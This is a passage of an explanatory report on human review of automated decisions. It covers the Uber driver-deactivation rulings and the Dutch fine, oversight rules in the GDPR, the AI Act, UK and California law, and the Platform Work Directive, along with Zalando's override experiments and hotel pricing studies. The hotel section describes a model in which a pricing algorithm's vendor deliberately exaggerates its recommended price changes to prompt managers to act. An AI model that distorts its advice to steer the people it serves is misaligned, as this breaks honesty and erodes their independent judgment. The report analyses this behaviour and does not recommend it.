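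A written record for each driver would have been stronger evidence, especially if it showed what each employee had looked at and why they agreed. Figures on how often reviewers rejected the software's accusations would also help. Suppose that 5% of accusations are false and reviewers recognise 60% of those. They should reject about 3% of all accusations, so the chance of no rejections is about 5% in 100 cases and less than one in a million in 500. A company with 500 confirmations in a row would have to explain whether its software was almost perfect or its reviewers were agreeing with everything.

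Requiring two people to agree is a weaker safeguard than it sounds unless the second review is blind. An employee who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the fraud may just agree, in which case the second check adds nothing.

The appeal was about access to information, so it did not settle whether the drivers had committed fraud. People subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary (Metikoš, 2023), explains that the court largely granted drivers' requests for information about the algorithms of Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to Eurofound, the court also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to explain the decisions.

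In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay two drivers €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). This was a penalty payment, separate from the regulator's fines, though some reports call it a fine.

### The default judgment

Another Amsterdam ruling from 2021, involving six other drivers, appears to contradict the district court's March decision. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) quotes the order annulling Uber's "automated decisions". The court told Uber to restore the accounts within a week or pay €5,000 a day, and awarded the drivers more than €100,000 in compensation, according to Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*.

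Uber did not appear in court, so it lost by default. The judgment therefore doesn't show how a court would have assessed evidence about Uber's reviewers. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said bailiffs had delivered the summons to Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. Uber said it would contest the judgment.

Newspapers covered the default judgment in April 2021, but the court had issued it on 24 February, before the contested ruling of 11 March. The April coverage can therefore give the false impression that the court accepted Uber's account and then changed its mind a month later.

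### The fine for automatic suspensions

The regulator's case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Suspended drivers could not take rides or earn money through Uber. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the fraud suspensions included drivers whom the software had flagged as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete.

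Uber says its staff reviewed permanent removals, but the regulator's finding on fraud concerned only the temporary suspensions that came earlier. The table shows how the disputes differ.

| Uber's action | Staff involvement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation for fraud, in the court case | Two employees had to agree, according to Uber | A court accepted this in 2021; the appeal court did not in 2023 |
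| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud | None, according to the regulator | Part of the 2026 fine, under appeal |
| Temporary suspension for low ratings | None, according to the regulator | Part of the 2026 fine, under appeal |
| Permanent removal for low ratings | None in some cases, according to the regulator; Uber denies this | Part of the 2026 fine, under appeal |

The second row is relevant to companies that freeze an account first and review it later. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, told the press that decisions like these "should have been looked at first by a human being" (PPC Land). A review before permanent removal does not restore the income a driver lost during the suspension.

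The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The published summary does not divide the fine between the two violations.

### Uber's reply and the appeal

Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate the suspended accounts without human review. It also denied that it had ever automated permanent removals.

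Even a short suspension can matter, particularly to full-time drivers. If software suspends 1,000 drivers for two days each and 200 of them are innocent, the innocent drivers lose 400 working days in total. The regulator has not published how long the suspensions lasted, so outsiders cannot judge how much income drivers lost.

Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, because it had deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the regulator has not given a total either. The number affected could matter on appeal, since the GDPR lists it as a factor in setting fines. The maximum, however, is 4% of worldwide turnover, and the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover.

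Uber said in a statement that the regulator had examined policies the company "discontinued years ago" (Associated Press, *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026). The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped, so the fine is poor evidence of how Uber treats drivers today.

Reports of the case give several dates, but all concern the same fine. The decision that Reuters saw was dated 17 August 2026, and the regulator announced it on 21 August. CNIL published its notice three days later. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published its notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, on 8 October.

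The European Data Protection Board says the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, while The Next Web and DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) give 2020 to 2022. The board's dates are probably right, because they come from the authorities. The 2020 starting date may come from the French complaint, which reached CNIL that year.

The Next Web reported in August that neither side had published the full decision, and the board's notice contains only a summary. Uber has appealed, and by 8 October no court had given a final ruling. Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*, expects the appeals could take several years.

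### What a reviewer must know, see and be able to change

In March 2025, the Dutch regulator began consulting on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land's summary, the draft's main requirement is that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case calls for it. A company that gives analysts an override button but reprimands them for using it would not meet this requirement.

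Britain has replaced the GDPR's Article 22 with its own Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

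Britain's rules on when a company may automate a decision are looser than the EU's. Mills & Reeve explain that a company can rely on its legitimate interests if it tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and obtain a human review. Uber could therefore have had a better case in Britain for suspending drivers first and reviewing their cases afterwards, but only with those safeguards. Britain also now has a simplified legal basis for using personal data to prevent crime, but a company that relies on it cannot make a significant decision by software alone.

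The British data protection regulator published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. In its older guidance on AI, the regulator already asks reviewers to weigh the software's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. Reviewers must also have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation.

California has the most exact definition. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare. Decisions about work include suspending an employee or independent contractor, and financial services include transferring money. Refusing to sell someone a television is not a significant decision under these rules.

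The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business must give notice before using the technology and usually let people opt out. One alternative to the opt-out is an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

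Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead deals mainly with design, requiring developers to build systems that people can properly oversee while they are in use. The table compares its requirements with the others.

| Rules | The reviewer must know | The reviewer must see | The reviewer must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, under the 2018 guidelines | Enough to judge the decision competently | All the relevant data | The decision |
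| UK, under the older AI guidance | How to weigh and interpret the recommendation | All available input data, and other relevant factors | The decision, against the recommendation if necessary |
| California | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | The decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's abilities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Output they can interpret, and signs of malfunction | The output, by ignoring or reversing it; they must also be able to stop the system |

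A company can meet these legal tests with reviewers who correct few errors, because the tests mostly cover whether reviewers are in a position to change a decision and barely cover how well they review. The analysts in the two experiments on online orders saw the customer's data and could decide either way. They would probably have passed the Californian test, yet they missed more than half of the fraud in every condition.

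The requirement that reviewers see relevant information may be the most useful one in practice. Even a reviewer with full authority has little chance of noticing the software's mistake if they see only the data that caused it, as probably happened in Michigan. For a suspended driver, the missing information might be a message to the passenger, a roadworks notice or the driver's own explanation.

### Which fraud and pricing systems the AI Act covers

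Article 14 applies only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by purpose, and only some fraud detection is exempt. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or calculate their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Point 4 covers recruitment and the management of workers, including systems that make decisions about ending a working relationship or monitor people's behaviour at work.

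| Use of AI | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Screening shop orders or card payments for fraud | No, not listed |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes, point 5(b) |
| Detecting financial fraud in loan applications | No, exception in point 5(b) |
| Monitoring drivers or couriers and removing them for suspected fraud | Yes, in most cases, point 4(b) |
| Setting an individual's price for life or health insurance | Yes, point 5(c) |
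| Setting prices for clothes, hotel rooms or car insurance | No, not listed |
| Withdrawing a person's public benefits on behalf of an authority | Yes, point 5(a) |

The fraud exception applies only to point 5(b). A platform could not use it to exempt a driver-monitoring system from point 4, even if the system's only purpose were to detect fraud. Point 4 refers to working relationships in general, and the AI Act's preamble makes clear that these include people who work through platforms. Some fraud detection systems are therefore high-risk under the Act, but not all.

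A developer can also get an exemption for a system that Annex III does list by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, such as one that judges drivers' honesty from their past behaviour.

Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it, but it doesn't require a person to approve each output. Under Article 26, companies that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act requires at least two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. That rule has some exceptions for public authorities and doesn't cover fraud or pricing.

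These duties do not yet apply to the systems in Annex III. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply, whether or not a system counts as high-risk.

### A stricter rule for platforms, and a proposed change to Article 22

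The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses Uber's situation more directly. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end the account of someone who works through a digital platform. The rule covers temporary suspensions and, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, has no exceptions for contracts or consent. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

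The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the automated systems, with the training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these employees for overriding a decision. The other rules largely leave out this pressure on reviewers, who may have the formal power to reverse a decision but good reason not to use it.

In November 2025, by contrast, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which companies may automate significant decisions. The change would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. It was still a proposal in August 2026, according to PPC Land. The amendments that postponed the AI Act's duties passed in a separate package and did not change the GDPR.

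PPC Land argues that the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed wording. That is plausible, because Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers required automatic suspensions. But the proposal keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, as well as companies' duty to inform people about automated decisions. Uber could have lost on those grounds instead.

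### Whether any rule fixes how often to check

None of these rules specifies how many decisions a company must sample. The 2018 GDPR guidelines recommend regular quality checks but give no interval. The British articles and Article 14 of the AI Act do not set an interval either.

Some of the rules set how often a company must review a whole system. Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions on workers at least every two years. California requires businesses to review their risk assessments for automated decision-making technology at least every three years, and sooner after an important change. A company could meet either requirement without re-examining a random sample of individual cases.

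US bank regulators came closest to a yearly rule. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance advised banks to review each model at least once a year to see whether it was working as intended. This included fraud models, but the guidance did not set a number of individual decisions to check each year.

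The 2011 guidance also advised banks to track overrides and find out whether they improved results. If staff often overrode a model, or if their overrides were consistently better than its output, the model probably needed rebuilding. A fraud team could do the same by comparing the outcomes of overridden cases with the software's predictions, though it would have to release some declined payments to learn whether they were legitimate.

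The regulators have since moved away from a fixed interval for validating models. In October 2025, the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate models every year, and revised guidance in April 2026 made the timing depend on each model's risk.

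## Zalando's experiments with blocking managers' price changes

A company that tracks overrides knows how often its staff replace the software's output, but not what would have happened if they hadn't. To find out, the online fashion retailer Zalando blocked its managers' price changes on randomly chosen items. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report two such experiments in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, with profit over about two weeks as the main measure.

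### Who sets and checks the prices

Every product starts at full price. Later, software sets a discount between 0% and 70% for each country and updates it weekly. It compares forecasts for 15 possible discounts to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Rules limit how much a price can change from week to week and how large a discount can be.

These limits matter because the forecasts are least reliable for prices that Zalando has rarely charged. In *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, a talk about Zalando's system, Gouttes (2024) points out that best-sellers never get large discounts, so the model has no data on how they would sell with one. One remedy in the talk is a rule capping discounts on the best articles at 10%.

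Category managers see the software's price and can override it. Each looks after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. The average category holds about 39,000 products, so managers pick out the ones they think they can price better, for example because they have noticed a new trend or stock is piling up. In interviews, managers also said they distrusted the software because they couldn't see how it reached its prices.

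Managers' overrides could only lower a price, and they always applied the same discount in every country. A manager who took 30% off a coat in Spain also took 30% off in Sweden, even if the software would have chosen 10% there. Using one discount everywhere saves work but doesn't account for differences in demand.

Pricing managers then approve the changes for each country in batches that can hold thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's targets. A bad discount on a single coat can therefore be approved without the pricing manager looking at it.

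Overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit, so each euro of revenue from an overridden price brought in less than half the average profit. Managers often chose items that were already selling badly, so this doesn't show that the overrides lost money. Most of the other prices went live as the software had set them. Streeck, Gellert and colleagues (2024), in *Tricks from the Trade for Large-Scale Markdown Pricing*, write that with so many products human oversight "cannot be guaranteed".

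### Blocking the overrides predicted to do worst

The first experiment was a pilot. To limit the risk, it included only the half of overrides that a forecast had ranked lowest. It ran for 15 days in 12 countries and covered 32,897 products, or 124,923 items counting each product once per country. The managers' discounts took effect as usual in the control group, while the software's prices stayed in place in the treatment group. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not adjust their behaviour to it.

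Customers who find one boot too expensive may buy a similar one. If the first boot were in the treatment group and the second in the control group, the control group would gain the sale that the treatment group lost, and blocking would seem to have a larger effect than it did. To reduce this problem, Huelden and colleagues sorted the items into 5,593 clusters of similar products and assigned whole clusters at random. They randomised products rather than customers to avoid charging two people different prices for the same item.

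Blocking the overrides raised prices by about 36% (a difference in logarithms of 0.305), so the typical blocked discount would have taken about a quarter off the software's price. Blocking also cut the number of items sold by 65% and revenue by 60%, but it raised profit by 237%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 178% to 295%.

Prices also varied more between countries once the uniform discounts were gone. Uniform pricing may be one reason these overrides did badly, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the discounts' size.

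### What the 237% measures

Huelden and colleagues calculate the relative effect on profit as

change caused by blocking / |expected profit without blocking|.

The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores a minus sign, which matters because some items were losing money. A rise of 237% could be a move from a profit of €100 to a profit of €337, or from a loss of €100 to a profit of €137. The figure also covers only the items in the experiment, so it does not mean that Zalando's overall profit more than tripled.

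The paper gives no amounts in euros, but its other results suggest which kind of change took place. Huelden and colleagues split the sample into the worst quarter of all overrides and the next-worst quarter. Blocking raised profit by 144% in the worst quarter and by 477% in the next-worst, but the absolute gain in the next-worst quarter was 58% smaller. Its percentage gain was larger because it was calculated from an expected profit close to zero. According to a footnote, expected profit was positive in one group and negative in the other.

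The table reconstructs the amounts, setting the gain in the worst quarter at €100 and assuming that the worst quarter was the one losing money.

| Overrides in the first experiment | Profit with overrides | Profit with overrides blocked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter | −€69 | €31 | €100 |
| Next-worst quarter | €9 | €51 | €42 |
| Average of the two | −€30 | €41 | €71 |

A gain of €71 on a loss of €30 is about 237%, so the reconstruction fits the headline figure. The items with the worst overrides probably sold at a loss on average under the managers' discounts, and at a modest profit when those discounts were blocked. Swapping the signs would fit the figure equally well, but it would mean that these items were the profitable ones.

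### Blocking every override

The second experiment ran for 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, or roughly five million items when each product is counted separately in each country. Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, regardless of the forecast for it. Pricing managers had approved overrides for about 7% of items.

| Effect of blocking overrides | Price | Number sold | Revenue | Profit |
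|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all items with overrides | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, worse half of overrides | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, better half of overrides | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |
| Second experiment, whole range | −0.3% | −6% | −4% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

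Among the items with overrides, the 95% interval for the effect of blocking on profit runs from about −29% to +4%. The managers' discounts may therefore have had little effect on profit overall, or they may have raised it quite a lot. A simpler comparison of the two groups during the experiment alone gives an effect of −30%, which is barely statistically significant. The main estimate is smaller because it also accounts for profit before the experiment, when the treatment group already earned about 22% less than the control group.

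The clearest result is that blocking the better half of the overrides lowered profit by 32%, with an interval of about −54% to −11%. The managers' discounts on these items therefore earned more profit than the software's prices.

The whole-range figures are a weak measure of the effect of overrides. Only 7% of profit came from overridden prices, so even a large effect on those items would change total profit by a percentage point or two, which is less than the margin of error. The small fall in prices across the range is probably a side effect. Huelden and colleagues believe the software lowered other prices to keep the overall level in balance once the managers' discounts were gone.

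The two experiments gave very different estimates of the harm done by bad overrides. Huelden and colleagues say the worse half of the overrides in the second experiment corresponds to the whole sample in the first. Yet blocking raised profit by 237% in the first experiment and by 11% in the second, where the interval ran from about −9% to +30%. They attribute the second result's lack of significance to its smaller sample, but a small sample can't explain a gap this wide. Part of the gap may come from measuring the change in profit as a percentage, which exaggerates it when expected profit is close to zero. The typical override had also cut the software's price by about 26% in the first experiment, against about 13% in the second, and deep discounts are more likely to sell goods at a loss.

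### How a forecast can sort the overrides

The ranking in both experiments used the "predicted margin difference", which is Zalando's forecast profit at the manager's price minus its forecast profit at the software's price. In an invented example, a jacket costs the shop €45. At the software's price of €90, the shop is forecast to sell 100 jackets and earn €4,500. A manager wants to charge €70. If forecast sales at that price are 150, the profit would be €3,750 and the difference −€750. If they are 240, the profit would be €6,000 and the difference +€1,500.

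In the second case, the forecast already favours €70, but a guardrail may have stopped the software from choosing it, for instance because a drop from €90 to €70 exceeded the weekly limit. Huelden and colleagues believe that this explains the good overrides. The guardrails protect Zalando from badly wrong forecasts, and a manager who knows the product can judge when it is safe to cross them. The researchers do not report how many profitable overrides crossed a guardrail, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

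The experiments do support the ranking. In the first, blocking the worst quarter brought a clearly larger gain than blocking the next quarter. In the second, the effects on profit in the two halves differed by 43 percentage points, which is about three standard errors if the halves are independent. But Zalando can't determine the exact cutoff for blocking from either experiment, because both split their samples in the middle.

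The ranking can also be wrong, because it relies on the same forecast that the software used to set the price. For example, a manager may know that a rival has just started an aggressive campaign, which Gouttes cites as the kind of information the system lacks. The forecast would then overestimate sales at the software's price, and the ranking could mark a sensible price cut as a bad override. Michigan's staff had a similar difficulty when they checked fraud accusations against the same wage averages that had produced them.

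An override also tends to move a price to a level for which the forecasting model has little data. Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, tested a method that tries to isolate the effect of price on demand. It did better than ordinary forecasts when the pricing policy changed and slightly worse when the policy stayed the same. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023), which describes Zalando's weekly demand model, named causal forecasts as the largest opportunity for improvement.

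Even a forecasting model with good average accuracy can overestimate the profit from prices set with it. Birr and colleagues simulated two forecasting models that were almost equally accurate and let an optimiser set discounts with each. They compared the week's profit with what an optimiser with perfect knowledge of demand would have earned. With the first model, predicted profit was 15% above that benchmark, but actual profit was 7% below it. With the second, predicted profit was 6% below and actual profit was 8% below. A filter built on the first model could reject good overrides because it would overestimate the profit from the software's own prices.

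### Asking the manager for a reason

Huelden and colleagues propose using the ranking to block inefficient overrides. A gentler version would use it as an escalation rule, reversing the usual arrangement in which software passes doubtful cases to people. It could work as follows:

1. The manager enters a discount.
2. The system calculates the predicted margin difference in each country.
3. If the predicted loss is small, or there is none, the discount takes effect.
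4. If the predicted loss is large, the system shows the manager the two forecasts and asks for a reason.
5. A second manager reads the reason and decides.

Asking for a reason instead of blocking the change automatically lets the manager mention the rival's campaign. Calculating the difference for each country would also help with uniform pricing, because the manager could keep the discount in Spain and drop it in Sweden.

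Zalando would have to keep the number of questions small. In the second experiment, 7% of five million items is about 350,000. Managers set one discount per product for all countries, so these items came from at least 44,000 products. If the system asked managers to explain their decisions on half of those products, someone would have to read more than 20,000 explanations in 13 days. Zalando could instead rank the overrides by predicted loss in euros and ask only about those with the largest losses, similar to how Walmart ranks its price alerts.

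To find out whether the rule works, Zalando would also have to let a few of the questioned discounts, chosen at random, take effect, for the same reason that a payment company releases some blocked orders. Unlike in the first experiment, managers would know about the rule. Some might think harder about their discounts, while others might learn to enter discounts just small enough to avoid being questioned.

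### Stock left over after two weeks

Blocking a discount leaves more goods unsold, and neither experiment tracked what happened to those goods afterwards. Suppose a shop has 100 coats that cost it €40 each. At the manager's price of €38, it sells them all and loses €200. At the software's price of €52, it sells 35 and earns €420 on them. These differences in price and sales are roughly the same as in the first experiment. Over two weeks, blocking the discount appears to gain €620, but that figure leaves out the 65 unsold coats.

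But 65 coats are still in the warehouse, and blocking was the better decision only if they later sell for more than about €30.50 each. At €25, the shop loses another €975, and blocking was a mistake. At €45, it earns another €325, and blocking was an even better decision than it first appeared.

This matters because Zalando doesn't aim to maximise profit over two weeks. Streeck and colleagues describe the aim as the most profit from a given stock over the whole season, and managers often intervene because they think an item is overstocked. Zalando's newer formula for sales campaigns includes the value of what remains. Birr and colleagues calculate the long-term profit from a discount d as

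LTP(d) = p(d) + (M − s(1 − R)) × γ,

where p(d) is the profit during the campaign, M the stock at the start, s the number of items sold, R the share that customers return, and γ the average profit Zalando expects from each remaining item. Scoring the override experiments in this way would have been a better test of what the managers were trying to do. The results could have moved in either direction, depending on whether the leftover stock was still profitable.

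Overrides may also have a slower effect, because they change the sales data the software learns from. Charles River Associates, a consultancy, summarises an analysis in which early human interventions are valuable mainly for this reason. At Zalando, a manager's unusual discount might provide data on how an item sells at a price the software would never have set, but that benefit would appear only in later forecasts.

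### Who ran the experiments, and what followed

Three of the four researchers, Huelden, Jascisens and Roemheld, worked for Zalando. The fourth, Tobias Werner, was at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, but his CV shows that he also held a fellowship at Zalando from August 2022 and was a research affiliate there until May 2024, two months after the paper appeared. The company had an interest in showing that its pricing system worked, though the paper also reports a result unfavorable to that system. In the second experiment, many managers' decisions beat the software's. Outsiders can't check the results without the data, and the paper shows the main effects only as percentages.

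The discussion paper by Huelden and colleagues does not appear to have been published in a journal. In May 2026, IDEAS, a catalogue of economics papers, listed only the discussion paper. Later work, including *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) and Zalando's June 2026 paper, still cites the 2024 version.

The 2026 paper by Birr and colleagues reports 23 more experiments, run in 12 countries during sales campaigns in 2023 and 2024. For half the items, staff still changed the old software's discounts by hand. For the other half, a new algorithm set the discounts. Profit was 6% higher with the new algorithm (interval 0.8% to 11%), and revenue did not differ significantly. These experiments can't show how much the manual changes had cost, because the new algorithm also had better forecasts and a different objective. Each lasted 4 to 10 days, so they have the same problem with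 leftover stock.

Under the new system, pricing managers now steer a campaign mainly by choosing α, the weight on revenue, after looking at forecasts for several values. Gouttes says α has only a theoretical meaning, so managers need a chart that links it to their financial targets. They remain responsible for those targets and can still intervene by hand.

### Customers and advertised discounts

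Profit also doesn't measure whether customers got a fair deal, so these results couldn't reflect a manager's concern about fairness. In the first experiment, customers paid about a third more for the affected items when overrides were blocked, and bought far fewer of them. Blocking overrides also widened the price differences between countries, so some customers may have paid more than others for the same item because of where they lived.

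The experiments also do not cover how Zalando advertised its discounts. EU rules require a shop that announces a price reduction to calculate it from the lowest price of the previous 30 days. ICPEN, a network of consumer protection authorities, reports that Belgian inspectors found Zalando calculating discounts from the original price instead. Notes from Poland reports that Poland's consumer authority fined Zalando and the shopping platform Temu almost 37 million zloty (€8.8 million) in total for misleading information on discounts. Omnia Retail, a pricing-software company, dates the fines to January 2026. Neither case concerned who had set the prices, and a discount could raise profit in an experiment even if it was advertised illegally.

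The 30-day rule also makes the effect of each override last longer than the experiments could measure. If a manager cuts a €100 coat to €70 for a week and the price then rises to €90, Zalando can't advertise €80 as a reduction until the €70 price is more than 30 days old.

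## Price overrides in hotels, wholesale and shops

At Zalando, the software's price took effect unless a manager changed it, and Huelden and colleagues found that the better half of those changes raised profit. Many other businesses use software only to recommend prices, so a price stays the same until a person changes it. The table shows who made the final pricing decision in six other settings and what researchers measured.

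| Setting | Who decides the final price | Evidence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel rooms | Hotel manager | Price records from nine hotels, and a simulation of full automation | Losses from charging more or less than the most profitable price |
| Fashion sales campaigns | Sales manager | Analysis of managers' decisions | How closely managers followed recommendations |
| Metal orders | Salesperson | Randomised experiment over eight working days | Profit per line of a quote |
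| Pharmacy products | Store manager | Field experiment | Sales and revenue |
| Car loans | Local sales staff | A lender's records, and a simulation of central pricing | Profit |
| Two-seller market game | Participant, unless they hand over control | Laboratory experiment with 300 people | Prices and profits |

### Hotel managers who rarely changed prices

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels that bought price recommendations from the same company. Most were family-run resort hotels with about 50 rooms. The data cover about 14 months and contain 5.9 million observations, each recording the price on one day for a particular room and arrival date.

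The company's algorithm recommends room prices based on bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices. When managers log in, they see each room's current price beside the recommended one. They can copy the recommendations with one click, but to enter a different price they have to open another screen and type it in.

The recommendations changed about once every seven days, but managers changed a price only about once every 35 days. The chance that a manager would change the price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation had not moved since the last price change, and above 11% if it had moved by more than 10%.

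When managers changed a price that had initially matched the recommendation, they copied the new recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% of the time after a large move. Across all the data, the average copying rate was 67%.

Managers most often departed from the software's advice by doing nothing. The 84% copying rate, which looks like rubber-stamping, leaves out these cases. A hotel that counted only typed-in prices as overrides would conclude its managers nearly always agreed with the software, even while most rooms were on sale at prices the software no longer recommended.

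### How rare attention leads to exaggerated advice

Garcia and colleagues argue that this inattention gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate. In their model, a hotel that charges p when the most profitable price is p\* loses

η(p − p\*)²,

where η is a constant. An error twice as large therefore costs four times as much. The hotel and the adviser both want this loss to be small, since the adviser charges a fixed fee and uses its clients' revenue gains in its advertising. They differ only in that changing a price takes up the manager's time and none of the adviser's.

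Suppose that demand picks up and the algorithm's data put the best price 10% above the current one. The model then works as follows:

1. The manager sees the recommendation but looks into the price only if the likely gain is worth the time. A larger recommended change suggests a larger gain.
2. The adviser would like prices to change more often than the manager does. It recommends a rise of 12% instead of 10%, because this makes a response more likely.
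3. A manager who knows that the advice is exaggerated reads 12% as 10%. If they work out their own price, they start from 10% and add what they know about the hotel.
4. Working out a price takes effort, so the manager usually copies the recommendation, and the room goes on sale at 12% above the old price.

The exaggeration causes a small loss compared with inaction. If nothing else has changed, leaving the price alone gives an error of 10 points and a loss of 100 units, while copying the recommendation gives an error of 2 points and a loss of 4. The adviser stops increasing the exaggeration when the added errors in copied prices would outweigh the benefit of more frequent price changes.

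The 12% in this example is based on the estimate that, across the nine hotels together, recommendations overstated price changes by a factor of about 1.2. The results for individual hotels imply factors from about 1.1 to 1.7, although the paper's introduction gives 1.05 to 1.5. The bias applied to both rises and cuts, so it did not push prices up or down overall.

The main evidence comes from the prices that managers typed in themselves. On average, they moved the price by about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. Taken at face value, this would imply an exaggeration of 1.39. The estimated exaggeration is lower because managers mostly entered their own price when their information contradicted the recommendation, which pulled down their average response.

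Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration by assuming that the adviser chose the most effective amount and that managers knew what that amount was. They got a similar estimate from managers' behaviour alone, without the assumption about the adviser. This supports the claim that managers treated the advice as exaggerated, but managers who wrongly distrusted unexaggerated advice would have behaved in much the same way.

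### What full automation might gain the hotels

The model splits the best price into three parts:

p\* = x + y + z.

The algorithm knows x. The manager learns y by paying attention to the room, for example by remembering that the hotel's chef is away, and learns z only by thinking harder. If the algorithm set every price by itself, it would use x and ignore the other two. Compared with never changing prices, it would avoid this share of the losses:

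σx² / (σx² + σy² + σz²),

where each σ² measures how much that part varies. The gain from automation therefore equals the algorithm's share of the information about the best price. Across the nine hotels, the estimates ran from 4% to 36%.

Although the managers had access to the rest of the information, they avoided only about 1% to 2% of the losses with the algorithm's advice, after counting the cost of their own time. If never changing prices cost the hotel with the most to gain €10,000 a year, its manager would save about €160 of that and full automation would save about €3,570. At the hotel with the least to gain, the savings would be about €20 and €390. These are reductions in pricing losses, so a 36% reduction does not mean a 36% rise in the hotel's profit.

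About 80% of the benefit of automation came from changing prices more often. Another 10% came from ending the exaggerated advice that delays in changing prices had encouraged, and the remaining 10% came from saving the manager the work of processing the information. Even if the automated system kept exaggerating, the first hotel in the example would still save about €3,270.

These gains come from a simulation, and none of the hotels fully automated its pricing. Managers could also do better than automation in the simulation if their information was good enough and acting on it took little effort. At three of the nine hotels, the best price depended mostly on information that only the manager could supply, so full automation would still have left large losses.

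According to Garcia and colleagues, some pricing companies already offer systems in which the algorithm changes prices within an agreed range and needs approval only for changes outside it. The researchers did not test this arrangement, but it would deal with the main problem they found, because routine changes would no longer wait for the manager. The adviser would also have less reason to exaggerate small changes.

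Workload also affected sales managers at a large fashion retailer, according to a study by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca that Garcia and colleagues cite. The managers received price recommendations during sales campaigns, and the number of prices they had to set was a key influence on how closely they followed the recommendations. A high rate of agreement in a busy week is therefore weak evidence that managers checked the prices and found them right.

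### Salespeople and models of their own pricing

Unlike the hotel managers, who rarely used the information they had, salespeople at an American metals wholesaler studied every order, but they priced similar orders differently. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer tested whether automating each salesperson's pricing to make it more consistent could help.

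The company sells aluminium and steel, cut to order, to local industrial firms. Its salespeople set a price for each quote, often after talking to the client. For each salesperson, the researchers built a statistical model that predicted the profit margin that person would normally charge, based on details such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the client's identity. The models were designed to reproduce each salesperson's usual pricing, not to find the most profitable price, and they did not use data on whether clients had accepted past quotes.

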